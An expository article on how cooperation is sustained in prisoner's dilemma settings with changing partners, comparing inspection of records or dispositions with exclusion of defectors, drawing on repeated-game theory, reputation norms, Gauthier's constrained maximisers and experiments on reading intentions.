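# Sustaining cooperation among agents: inspecting records and code, or keeping defectors out of play

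## What problem do the two mechanisms solve?

In game theory, an agent cooperates when it gives something up so that another agent gains more than the first one loses. Two agents who both cooperate end up better off than two who both refuse. But each does better still by taking the other's help and giving none, which is why cooperation among self-interested agents needs explaining. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this question since the 1950s, very often using a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma.

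Two mechanisms can keep agents cooperating when their partners change. Agents can inspect a partner's past actions or decision rules and treat it accordingly. Or they can refuse to start games with cheats and leave any they are already playing with them, so that cheats play less and earn less. The prisoner's dilemma shows why cooperation is harder to sustain when partners change.

### A single game between strangers

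Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker named it and added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives an example with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. Both prefer two caps to one, so each does better by keeping their own, whatever the other does. Yet both would rather swap than stay as they are.

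Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, while defecting changes neither. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Game theorists write R for the reward of mutual cooperation (here 2), T for the temptation to exploit a cooperator (3), S for the sucker's payoff (−1) and P for the punishment of mutual defection (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, by Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, uses the same four numbers to illustrate the evolution of cooperation.

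If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because helping takes 1 from the player and doesn't affect what the player receives. A player can work this out without knowing anything about the partner. If both defect for this reason, each earns 0 instead of the 2 they would have earned by cooperating.

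This result is about payoffs, and people do not always act on it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that some people cooperate even in encounters that will never recur. But an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to cooperate in a game that nobody else will hear of.

### The same partner again tomorrow

Flood and Dresher had asked colleagues at RAND to play several rounds, and the players seemed to become more cooperative over time. According to Hilbe and colleagues, the mathematician John Nash objected that this was a different game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The games differ because a player who will meet the same partner again can respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next.

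Suppose that after every round the pair plays another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. If δ is 0.8, a pair plays 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. Suppose also that the partner plays the grim trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever.

Cooperating with such a partner in every round earns R + δR + δ²R + ..., which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns T in this round and at most P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation is at least as good when

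R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 10 and defection 3. Delaying defection does not help, since a player who reaches round four with no defections so far faces the same comparison as in round one. The threat of permanent defection is also believable, because once both players are defecting, one who returns to cooperation alone loses 1 a round.

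The uncertain ending does some of the work here. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start. (Real people mostly ignore this argument in long games until the last few rounds.)

A δ above 1/3 makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. For payoffs equivalent to the ones above, their statistical model estimates that the cooperation rate in the opening round of a subject's first repeated game is 49% when δ is about 0.1 and 62% when it is about 0.9.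 By the fifteenth repeated game, the rates are 20% and 81%, which suggests that people learn to respond more strongly to the prospect of meeting again.

Much of the remaining variation comes from doubt about whether the partner plays grim trigger or always defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure how confident a player must be that the partner plays grim trigger before cooperating is worth the risk, and they find high cooperation only where this threshold is low. It is low in the running example at δ = 0.8, where grim trigger earns more on average than constant defection when the chance of facing another grim-trigger player exceeds one in eight.

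### When the partner is somebody new

All of this depends on the victim meeting the defector again. If every player gets a new partner after each round, and nobody knows what the new partner did before, a defector can take 3 from one cooperator and then 3 from the next. The cheated player can still defect in the following round, but the loss falls on someone who had nothing to do with it. The prospect of more rounds doesn't deter the defector, because each round brings a new partner to exploit.

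Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write that ordinary repeated games do not apply to real societies, where people can cheat and escape. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, suggest that this problem is worst in rapidly developing economies, where migration and new occupations leave people dealing with strangers, which makes it easier to cheat and disappear. In a small village, everybody soon hears of a dispute, and a rich modern economy keeps credit histories and criminal records.

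*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed one way to sustain cooperation among strangers who know only their own experience. Defection spreads by contagion. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting on everyone, their partners do the same, and the collapse eventually reaches the player who began it. A sufficiently patient player will therefore not want to defect first.

This arrangement is fragile, because one member who defects out of habit or by malfunction is enough to bring down the whole community. Wolitzky (2022) argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that once a model allows for a few such players, communities need to sanction particular people, which takes a good deal of information. In Wolitzky's account, cooperation in populations so large that they are effectively infinite requires either that the same agents keep dealing with each other or that agents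 can learn something about their current partner.

### Worse games or fewer games

What a defector earns over a stretch of time is the product of two things:

total payoff = play rate × average payoff per game,

where the play rate is the number of games the agent gets in that time. Inspection lowers the average payoff, because partners who recognise a defector stop cooperating with it. Exclusion lowers the play rate.

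If a lone defector plays among cooperators and everyone plays ten games a month, each cooperator earns 2 per game, or 20 a month. The defector earns 3 per game, or 30 a month, as long as no one recognises it. If some partners recognise it and defect in return, it earns 0 from them and 3 from the rest, so its average falls below 2 once more than a third of its partners recognise it. With exclusion, the defector still earns 3 in every game it plays, but it may find fewer games. It would earn 21 a month from seven games and 18 from six, so it falls behind the cooperators when it plays less than two thirds as often as they do.

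That calculation assumes that an agent with nobody to play with earns nothing. If it earned 1 for each missed game, the defector would get 22 from six games played and four missed, and would still be ahead. It would have to miss more than half its games before cheating left it worse off. How well exclusion works therefore depends heavily on what an agent earns by sitting out, called its outside option. The outside option matters to cooperators too, since they also receive it while they turn partners down.

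Many models give every agent the same number of games, which hides differences in play rate. Argasinski and Broom (2017), in *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics*, model the interaction rate separately and show that it seriously affects how populations evolve. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* notes that social interactions take time, so nobody can have an unlimited number of them. Scoring agents by their average payoff per game would give the excluded defector a 3 and rank it above every cooperator, however seldom it played.

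The economist Gordon Tullock thought merchants had always understood this. In a 1985 passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015), he warned the uncooperative trader that "you may find you have no one to noncooperate with".

The two mechanisms often work together. A buyer who reads a seller's bad ratings and shops elsewhere has used inspection to decide whom to exclude. But exclusion can also be based on personal experience alone, as when a player leaves a partner who has just cheated it, and inspection can protect a player who has no choice of partner. Because the mechanisms have different requirements, it is useful to distinguish them.

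### What there is to inspect

The simplest thing to inspect is a record of what the partner did in earlier games. Online marketplaces such as eBay depend on these records. Buyers and sellers there may live thousands of miles apart and deal with each other only once, as Wolitzky notes, but a cheated buyer can leave a bad rating for later customers to see. A record only covers past behavior, and a seller with fifty honest sales can still cheat on the next one.

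Before an agent acts, observers may also be able to judge its disposition, meaning what it seems likely to do, from its face, manner or way of talking, even when it has no history. The philosopher David Gauthier discussed players whose intentions are completely visible, and called this property transparency. Nobody believes that people are transparent, but they often predict one another correctly, so they are at least translucent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries may be easier to read because they may have to deliberate in public. But even if observers read an intention correctly, it is unclear why the agent would carry it out if it would benefit more from dropping it.

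That worry mostly goes away when the partner is a computer program whose code others can read. Peter Danielson, another philosopher, modelled agents as programs that may let other programs read and execute them. A program cannot later abandon its decision rule, so inspection reveals the move itself, provided that the code shown is the code that runs and that the reader can work out what it does. The second condition can be hard to meet, because if each of two programs tries to work out the other's move before choosing its own, they may loop for ever.

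### Who meets whom

How well any of this works depends on how players are matched. In the oldest models of reciprocity, players are paired at random and stay together until the game ends, so a wronged player can retaliate but cannot leave. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners*, this setting favoured strategies that punish from within the partnership, such as tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move.

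Under forced rematching, every player gets a new partner after each round, so players can't personally retaliate against a defector or stay with a good partner. Defecting doesn't lower a player's play rate, because the rule guarantees it another game. Only information that travels with the players, or contagion, can restrain defectors.

Free choice of partner lets players decide for themselves whom to play with. Some models let them decline before a game begins, while others require them to play at least one round before they can leave. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) studies the second arrangement. After each round, a pair breaks up by chance with probability 1 − δ, and either partner can also choose to leave. Everyone without a partner goes into a pool and is paired at random, with no information about anyone's past. So δ determines how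 long a partnership lasts on average only if both partners want to stay.

Freedom to leave limits how much a partner can punish a cheat. Ghosh and Ray observe that no partner can push a cheat's earnings below what the cheat would get by leaving and starting again with someone else. The cheated partner can also leave, so exit protects cooperators from a bad partner. But it also allows defect-and-run, in which an agent cheats a new partner, leaves and then cheats the next one.

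Most real dealings fall between fixed pairs and free choice of partners. Graser and colleagues describe a spectrum, with some partnerships easy to dissolve and others much harder. Tullock limited his warning to broad markets with many alternatives. What happens to cooperation when there are few alternatives, or when leaving a bad partner is nearly as bad as putting up with one?

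## How does a visible track record make cooperation pay among strangers?

When players are forced to change partners, those who are cheated have to leave punishment to others. If nobody knows anything about a new partner, others can only punish blindly, through the contagion Kandori described, in which every victim starts defecting on everyone. Records let players punish the one who cheated, but they also create a new difficulty, because an agent that defects on a cheat gets a defection on its own record.

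### How fast contagion travels

Each defector meets only one partner per round, so the number of defectors can at most double each round. Suppose 1,000 players have the payoffs of the running example and a 0.8 chance of playing another round. A player who always cooperates expects to earn 10 in total. One who always defects expects nearly 13, even if defection spreads as fast as possible, because the game will probably end before many of the others have started defecting. In a group of ten, a constant defector expects only about 7, so the threat of contagion deters defection.

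Contagion can sustain cooperation in larger groups if players are more patient. Defection spreads exponentially at first, so the patience required grows only with the logarithm of the population, as Wolitzky explains. But a patient player who has been cheated might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder, for instance by having everyone return to cooperation at random times. These restarts also allow cooperation to survive rare mistakes, as long as the population stays the same size while the mistakes become rarer.

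The threat of contagious defection doesn't help against players who defect out of habit. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that if each player has some small, fixed chance of being a habitual defector, average payoffs fall towards those of mutual defection as the population grows, however patient everyone is. One more defector in a large population hardly changes what the others do, so an ordinary player can defect too and get away with it. Heller and Mohlin (2018) likewise point out in *Observations on Cooperation* that a player in a large population should assume the contagion has already begun somewhere, even after a long run of good partners.

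Recognising faces does little by itself to sustain cooperation in a large population. A player learns what one partner did in each round, so keeping track of a thousand people takes something like a thousand rounds, and a punishment that far off deters nobody. Wolitzky reports that gossip can make cooperation possible again. If partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, the information each player receives grows with the population. A public record can also support cooperation, without players having to exchange this information themselves.

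### How often must a partner see a defection?

Suppose each player has a chance q of seeing what a new partner did in its previous game, and defects if it sees a defection. Cooperating costs c = 1 and gives the partner b = 3. A player who defects saves c now. With probability δ there is another round, and with probability q the next partner has seen the defection and withholds b. Cooperation pays when

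δqb ≥ c, or q ≥ c/(δb) = 1/(0.8 × 3) ≈ 0.42.

If everyone sees everything, q is 1 and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/3. Two players who stay together and use grim trigger face the same threshold, so with a perfect record strangers can deter cheating as well as a regular partner could.

The required visibility depends heavily on how much cooperation benefits the partner. If the benefit were only 1.5, q would have to be at least 0.83. If it were below 1.25, no level of visibility would be enough.

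Making the record permanent does not lower the threshold. Suppose one defection marks a player for good, and each later partner has a chance q of noticing the mark. A single defection now does the player more harm, but a marked player has no good record left to protect and may as well defect in every round. It earns 3 in the first round and 3(1 − q) in each of an expected four later rounds, for a total of 15 − 12q. Cooperating earns 10, so it does at least as well only when q is at least 5/12, or about 0.42, the same threshold as before.

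This calculation assumes that players can't shed a record by changing their names. It also assumes that cooperators never have a reason to defect, but they do once there is a cheat to punish.

### When punishing a cheat looks like cheating

Suppose Ben cheated somebody in the last round, and his new partner, Ana, can see this. The rule requires her to defect on him, which saves her 1. But her next partner will see only that she defected, and may defect on her in turn, which reduces her payoff by 2.4q on average. She therefore does better by cooperating with Ben whenever q is above 0.42, the same condition that makes her cooperate with honest partners. If everyone reasons like Ana, nobody punishes Ben, and players again gain by cheating.

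Nowak and Sigmund introduced image scoring in 1998. As Heller and Mohlin describe it, each agent looks at its partner's last few actions and defects if it finds more than a certain number of defections. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) identifies a critical weakness in image scoring: withholding help from defectors damages an agent's own reputation, while helping them erodes the discrimination that cooperation needs. Leimar and Hammerstein's 2001 simulations also found that cooperation under image scoring was unstable.

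Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) formalize the difficulty in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*. In their model, agents live for a random number of rounds, newcomers replace those who die, and each agent's record depends only on its own actions. They study strict equilibria, in which every agent strictly prefers its prescribed move to the alternative. They prove that if an agent gains at least as much by defecting on a cooperator as by defecting on a defector, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to always defect.

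In the running example, an agent gains 1 by defecting whether its partner cooperates or defects, so the theorem applies. Changing one payoff shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an exploited agent loses 2 instead of 1. Defecting on a cooperator still gains 1, but defecting on a defector now saves 2. If an agent loses 1.5 in future business when a defection goes on its record, that loss deters it from cheating but not from defending itself. If an exploited agent loses only 0.5, any loss of future business large enough to prevent cheating will also prevent agents from punishing cheats.

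Clark and colleagues find that if records contain errors, cooperation needs a further condition even when self-defence is worth more than cheating. (They consider only equilibria in which no two partners could both do better by agreeing to play differently.) It is enough for the gain from cheating to be smaller than the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If it is larger, the loss from being exploited has to be much larger still, and some agents have to cooperate even with known defectors. Doing so makes their own records deteriorate more slowly, so fewer of them end up as permanent defectors.

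Satoru Takahashi got around the theorem in 2010 by giving up strict preferences. In a simple version for the running example, everybody cooperates with a partner who cooperated last time, and cooperates with probability 7/12 with a partner who defected. Defecting then saves 1 now and loses 0.8 × 3 × 5/12 = 1 later. Agents are therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to treat good and bad partners differently.

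The trouble is that they have no reason to. An agent that cooperates with everybody earns just as much, and if enough agents drift that way, defectors will do better than both. Heller and Mohlin conclude that for payoffs like these, where the two gains from defecting are equal, none of the cooperative arrangements is evolutionarily stable if agents see only their partners' past actions. (An evolutionarily stable arrangement is one in which a small group of agents trying something else would earn less.)

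### Judging the reason for a defection

In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule called standing, which *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) compares with image scoring. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone who is in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't affect your own, so Ana can defect on Ben, who is in bad standing, and her next partner will still cooperate with her.

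Standing is one of many possible norms. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (2021) describes a norm as guiding both how agents act and how they judge one another. If agents are either good or bad, a judge who considers the actor's reputation, the partner's reputation and the action has eight kinds of case to classify. Combining every way of classifying these cases with every way of acting on the resulting reputations gives 4,096 norms.

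In the 2000s, Ohtsuki and Iwasa compared rules for assigning reputations and identified the "leading eight", which keep cooperation high and resist defectors. Under all eight, agents earn a good name by cooperating with a good partner and a bad name by defecting on one. A good agent can also defect on a bad partner without losing its good name. The rules differ in three less important cases, all involving a bad partner: when a good agent cooperates, when a bad agent cooperates, and when a bad agent defects. Image scoring is not among the eight because it counts every defection as bad.

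These norms require a great deal of information. To decide whether Ana's defection was justified, an observer needs to know Ben's standing when she defected. That depends on the standing of whoever Ben had defected on, and so on. Somebody has to keep the labels up to date, and everyone has to accept them. For this reason, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky argue in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* that standing models are not informationally robust.

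### Records that show both players' moves

Recording what the partner did may be enough. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) takes as its example a group of eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who used a rule of this kind, described by the economic historian Avner Greif. The traders relied on one another as agents overseas and agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated a member of the group. If such a cheat traded as a merchant himself, agents who cheated him did not count as cheats.

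Gaudeul and colleagues model agents who know two things about a partner: what it did in its last game, and what the other player in that game had done in the game before. This gives four possible histories, and so 16 rules for whom to help. One of them, like the traders' rule, is to help everybody except an agent that refused to help someone who had recently cooperated. The model includes small errors in acting and in reading histories. Without errors, everybody in a cooperative population would have a clean history, so a rule that punishes cheats would lead to the same behaviour as one that helps everybody. Only two stable equilibria involve cooperation, and both contain agents with different rules, so a population can cooperate even though its members disagree about what counts as bad behaviour.

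Clark and colleagues obtain a stronger result with records that list both players' moves in every past game. An agent is in good standing if all its games ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two agents cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect. If Ana is in good standing and meets Ben, who is not, they see each other's records and both defect. Ana keeps her good standing because her record shows that the defection was mutual. If she defects against a partner who cooperates, her record shows that she alone defected, and she loses her good standing.

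With suitable adjustments for errors, this brings cooperation as close to universal as one likes in any prisoner's dilemma, provided agents live long and errors are rare. In one version, agents can recover their good standing after a set number of mutual defections. The number has to be large enough to deter cheating and small enough that most agents are in good standing at any time.

Under this rule, a cooperator who gets cheated loses its good standing along with the cheat. Its record now contains a game in which it alone cooperated, and the same entry would appear if it had failed to punish a partner in bad standing. Since the record does not include the partner's standing, nobody can tell the two cases apart.

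Agents can avoid this problem by punishing defectors with a refusal to play. Clark and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which either player can also walk away, leaving both with less than they would get from cooperating. A player loses by walking away from a cooperator, so nobody is tempted to do it, and observers don't have to work out whether a refusal was justified. Records of each agent's own actions are then enough to sustain cooperation. Clark and colleagues relate this to a dispute about human evolution. Some researchers argue that people sustained cooperation by punishing cheats even though this left the punishers worse off, while others argue that people mostly avoided cheats.

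### How much should a new partner see?

More information about a partner's past does not always help cooperation. Heller and Mohlin study very patient agents who meet once, at random, in an infinitely large population. Before playing, each agent privately sees a small random sample of the partner's past games. A few agents follow fixed habits regardless of what they earn, and cooperation has to survive their presence.

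Heller and Mohlin scale payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. They write g for the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l for the loss from cooperating with a defector. Dividing the running example's payoffs by two gives g = l = 0.5. The table shows when agents who see at least two past games can sustain full cooperation.

| What an agent sees of each sampled game | Condition for cooperation | Running example |
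|---|---|---|
| The partner's action | g < l | On the borderline |
| Whether both players cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 | Met: 0.5 < 0.75 |
| Both players' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 | Met: 0.5 < 0.75 |
| The partner's action, only if the other player cooperated | None | Met |

In the running example, seeing only the partner's past actions is the weakest arrangement for sustaining cooperation. At the borderline, a cooperative equilibrium exists but is not evolutionarily stable.

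When agents see only their partners' past actions, the strategy that sustains cooperation is to cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some agents defect and others cooperate. If nobody punished a single defection, an agent could cheat occasionally with little risk of punishment, because hardly anyone would happen to see two of its defections. If everybody punished a single defection, and agents each saw two of a partner's past games, each defection would provoke about two more and cooperation would collapse.

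In the running example, the right proportion of punishers is one agent in six. With samples of two, about two later partners will see each defection. If a sixth of them punish it, the defector can expect a third of a punishment. A defector loses 3 from each punishment, so the expected loss is 1, exactly equal to the gain from defecting.

Sometimes outsiders can tell only that a past game went badly, with each side blaming the other. A defection against a cooperator then damages both players' records. In the running example, each defection must still provoke, on average, at least a third of a retaliation against the cheat to deter cheating. The victim's record looks just as bad, so the victim faces the same retaliation, and each defection causes at least two thirds of a further defection in total. The chain can still die out if that total stays below one. If cheating gained more than half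 of what a retaliation takes away, each defection would cause more than one other, and the conflict would spread through the whole population.

The condition is the same when agents can see both players' actions, even though this should show who was to blame. When cheating is very tempting, agents have to retaliate so often that most lone defections come from ordinary agents punishing someone. A lone defection is therefore less worrying than a mutual one, which probably involved a habitual defector. So agents would want to defect on partners with mutual defections in their past. Punishing a defector would then damage the punisher's reputation once again, because it would leave a mutual defection on the punisher's record.

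Clark and colleagues avoid this because both partners know each other's records. Ben expects Ana to punish him by defecting, so he defects too, and everybody treats mutual defection as harmless. In Heller and Mohlin's model, Ben doesn't know what Ana has seen, so he may well cooperate while she punishes him. Later observers will then see that she defected on a cooperator.

The kind of record that sustains cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma shows only how an agent treated partners who cooperated. Future partners can see whether the agent cheated a cooperator, but not whether it defected on a defector. An agent can therefore punish anyone it expects to defect without being judged for it later, however large or small the gains from cheating.

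Credit reports are another case in which showing less is better. Bhaskar and Thomas, whose work Wolitzky summarises, consider lenders who see a borrower's defaults over a fixed number of past periods. A borrower whose only default is about to drop off the report will soon have a clean record to protect, so a lender can safely lend to him, which shortens the punishment by one period. The same reasoning then applies to the next-oldest default, and so on until no punishment is left. But if the report shows only whether there was a default in those periods, lenders can't tell which defaults are about to drop off, and the threat of being refused credit deters default again.

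### When observers disagree

The records discussed so far have contained at most occasional errors, but the people who write them may have reasons to be dishonest. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. A buyer who expected this might keep quiet about a bad seller. In 2008 eBay prevented sellers from retaliating by letting only buyers rate. This made the ratings more honest, but a record of only one side's behaviour makes it harder to tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. Airbnb, by contrast, lets users look up what their partners have said about earlier partners.

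Without a shared record, agents have to rely on their own observations, so they can disagree about who has cheated even if they all follow the same norm. Suppose everyone follows Sugden's standing rule, and Dan mistakenly believes that Cara cheated somebody. When he meets her he defects, as the rule allows him to do with a cheat. People who think Cara is honest now consider Dan a cheat. Erin is one of them, so she defects when she meets him. Anyone who shares Dan's view of Cara then thinks Erin has cheated an honest man. One mistake has led to two defections and a growing disagreement about who deserves help, even though everyone followed the rule.

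Image scoring would have limited this damage. It judges Dan by his action alone, so observers who saw that action correctly would agree about him whatever they thought of Cara. Rules that excuse justified punishment are more vulnerable to disagreement because they base each judgement on earlier ones. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and co-workers found that most of the leading eight norms are no longer stable when reputations are private and observers sometimes misperceive actions.

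Later researchers have looked for ways to stop a single mistake from spreading. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) replaces the labels good and bad with numerical scores, and agents cooperate with anyone whose score is high enough. One mistaken observation then lowers Cara's score a little without making Dan see her as a cheat. In 2024, Sebastián Michel-Mata and co-workers found that observers can come to agree in their private opinions without any central record if they judge people on several actions and tolerate some bad ones. Heller and Mohlin's agents behave similarly, since all of them punish two defections but some overlook a single one.

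## How well must agents read each other's intentions?

A record doesn't help with a partner who has no past, or with one who is about to cheat for the first time. The agent can then only judge what its partner intends. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if people can judge this well enough, even a purely self-interested person has reason to become someone who keeps agreements, including in a single game with a stranger. How well they have to judge depends heavily on how many other people are disposed to keep agreements.

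### The constrained maximiser

Gauthier's straightforward maximiser always takes the option that benefits it most, so it defects in any single prisoner's dilemma. His constrained maximiser will give up some of what it could get. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes Gauthier's definition and reduces it to a rule for the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and cooperates if it would do better on average than under mutual defection.

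In the running example, if the partner cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 on average. When x is above 1/3, this is more than the 0 from mutual defection, so the constrained maximiser cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 1 more. Otherwise it defects.

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and earn 2, but they defect on straightforward maximisers and earn 0. Straightforward maximisers always earn 0, because nobody cooperates with them. If a share r of the population are constrained maximisers, becoming one raises an agent's average payoff from 0 to 2r.

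### The threshold for translucent agents

Gauthier's second argument applies to people who are only translucent, meaning that others sometimes misread their intentions. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained one, cooperates, and loses out. In every other case both players defect and earn P.

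A constrained maximiser then expects

P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S),

where the middle term is its gain from its own kind and the last term is what it loses to cheats. A straightforward maximiser gains only when it fools somebody, so it expects

P + rq(T − P).

Being a constrained maximiser is better when the first amount is larger. Dividing by rq(R − P) and rearranging gives

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P).

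In the running example, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 0.5(1 − r)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 51 |

Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than 1.5 times q, because a cheat who goes unnoticed earns 3, while a cooperator earns 2. The required ratio rises steeply as constrained maximisers become rarer, since each of them meets more agents who might fool it and fewer who will cooperate in return.

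Say p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. In an evenly split population, constrained maximisers average 0.5 and straightforward maximisers 0.3. If only one agent in ten is a constrained maximiser, constrained maximisers average −0.06 and straightforward maximisers 0.06. So agents who read each other this well can sustain cooperation once they make up more than a quarter of the population. Below that share, they would do better as straightforward maximisers.

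The formula leaves out the case where two constrained maximisers meet and one recognises the other, but the other misreads it and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to Gauthier's argument. In the running example, including it makes the threshold easier to reach, because one agent loses 1 and the other gains 3, so together they do better than if both had defected. If each agent recognises its own kind with chance a, independently of the other, a meeting between two of them is worth 2a to each on average, and a replaces p in the condition. An agent that recognises 70% of its own kind and trusts 30% of cheats has a ratio of 2.3. That is enough in an evenly split population, even though two such agents recognise each other only 49% of the time.

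### Problems with choosing a disposition

All of this treats r as fixed, which is odd because Gauthier started by distinguishing choices in a fixed environment from choices among people who are responding to each other. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he thought egoism worked in the first case but failed in the second. A shopper in a perfectly competitive market faces given prices and can get the best deal available. But if Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane does, neither can treat the other's choice as given.

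Mintoff objects that Gauthier then treats the choice of disposition as if it were like the shopper's choice. If other people are choosing their dispositions too, r depends on what they expect of one another. Franssen raises the same difficulty and suggests that the argument may cover only a single rational actor who joins a population of people following fixed rules. This seems right as far as rational choice goes. In the example with p/q = 3, an agent should become a constrained maximiser if it expects more than a quarter of the others to be constrained maximisers, but not if it expects fewer. If all the agents share either expectation, their choices make it true.

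Mintoff also describes a problem that arises even if everyone is transparent. Suppose each of two agents will cooperate if it expects the other to. Even if both can see this, neither can tell what will happen, because mutual defection fits their rules as well as mutual cooperation does. Defining constrained maximisers as agents who cooperate with constrained maximisers is circular, so it doesn't tell an agent what to look for. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking at whether the partner, moving second, would cooperate after seeing the other player cooperate, which straightforward maximisers would not do.

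Gauthier's argument also compares only two dispositions. Peter Danielson proposed a third, the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only when it must do so to get cooperation back. It cooperates with constrained maximisers and earns 2. But when it meets someone who cooperates with everybody, it defects and earns 3, while a constrained maximiser would cooperate and earn 2. If the population contains some of these unconditional cooperators and everyone is transparent, reciprocal cooperators do better than constrained maximisers.

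An agent might also drop its intention to cooperate once a partner has decided to trust it. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers reject that step. An agent that could look trustworthy and change its mind at the last moment would earn 3 from every constrained maximiser it met, so the argument needs a reason why an agent's conduct would match its appearance.

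### Why would a disposition show?

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a motive not to cheat, even when cheating pays, so the feeling helps keep that person honest. Feelings also tend to show in the face and voice. According to Myagkov and Orbell in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Frank was especially interested in signs that people can't consciously control. Others can believe these signs because they are hard to fake.

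Frank did not think this would get rid of defectors. Studying people takes effort, and how much effort is worthwhile depends on how many defectors there are. Suppose that in the running example a cooperator can make sure of finding another cooperator by studying people carefully, and that the effort lowers its payoff by 0.5, to 1.5. If it instead trusts whoever comes along, and a share h of the population cooperates, it gets 3h − 1 on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when h is below five sixths. Above that, cooperators stop checking, defectors do better than cooperators, and defectors spread until checking is worthwhile again. The population settles at around one defector in six.

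The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a person can be firmly committed to cooperating and give no sign of it. If cooperators do trust some sign, a defector who displays it earns 3 a game, so evolution should favour defectors who can display it. The biologist Robert Trivers had similarly argued that animal signals may evolve to carry misinformation as easily as information.

Myagkov and Orbell's model compares how well judges read intentions with how persuasively cooperators and defectors present themselves as trustworthy. Defectors can gain an advantage only if they are more persuasive than cooperators and also better at persuading than judges are at reading them. Frank's argument gives reasons to doubt that defectors would meet both conditions. But a defector who deceives someone earns more than a cooperator who tells the truth, which might lead to more investment in deception. Theory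 doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Myagkov and Orbell tested this with students from two university classes. In each session, two groups sat in full view of each other wearing numbers. To measure how cooperative each student was, the experimenters paired students at random for the first five games without telling them who their partners were. The later games variously let students pick any partner from the other group, choose in turn from those still available, or bid for partners in an auction. Students weren't told how their games had gone, so they had no record of each other's play and had to judge by appearance.

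The students tended to choose the wrong partners, favoring people who had never cooperated in the opening games over those who had cooperated in at least three of the five. When students could pick freely, the probability of going unchosen was .07 in one class and .08 in the other for people who had never cooperated, compared with .23 and .21 for the frequent cooperators. When students chose in turn, the probability of being in the first half of those picked was .56 and .62 for people who had never cooperated, compared with .19 and .21 for the frequent cooperators. Bids in the auctions showed the same tendency.

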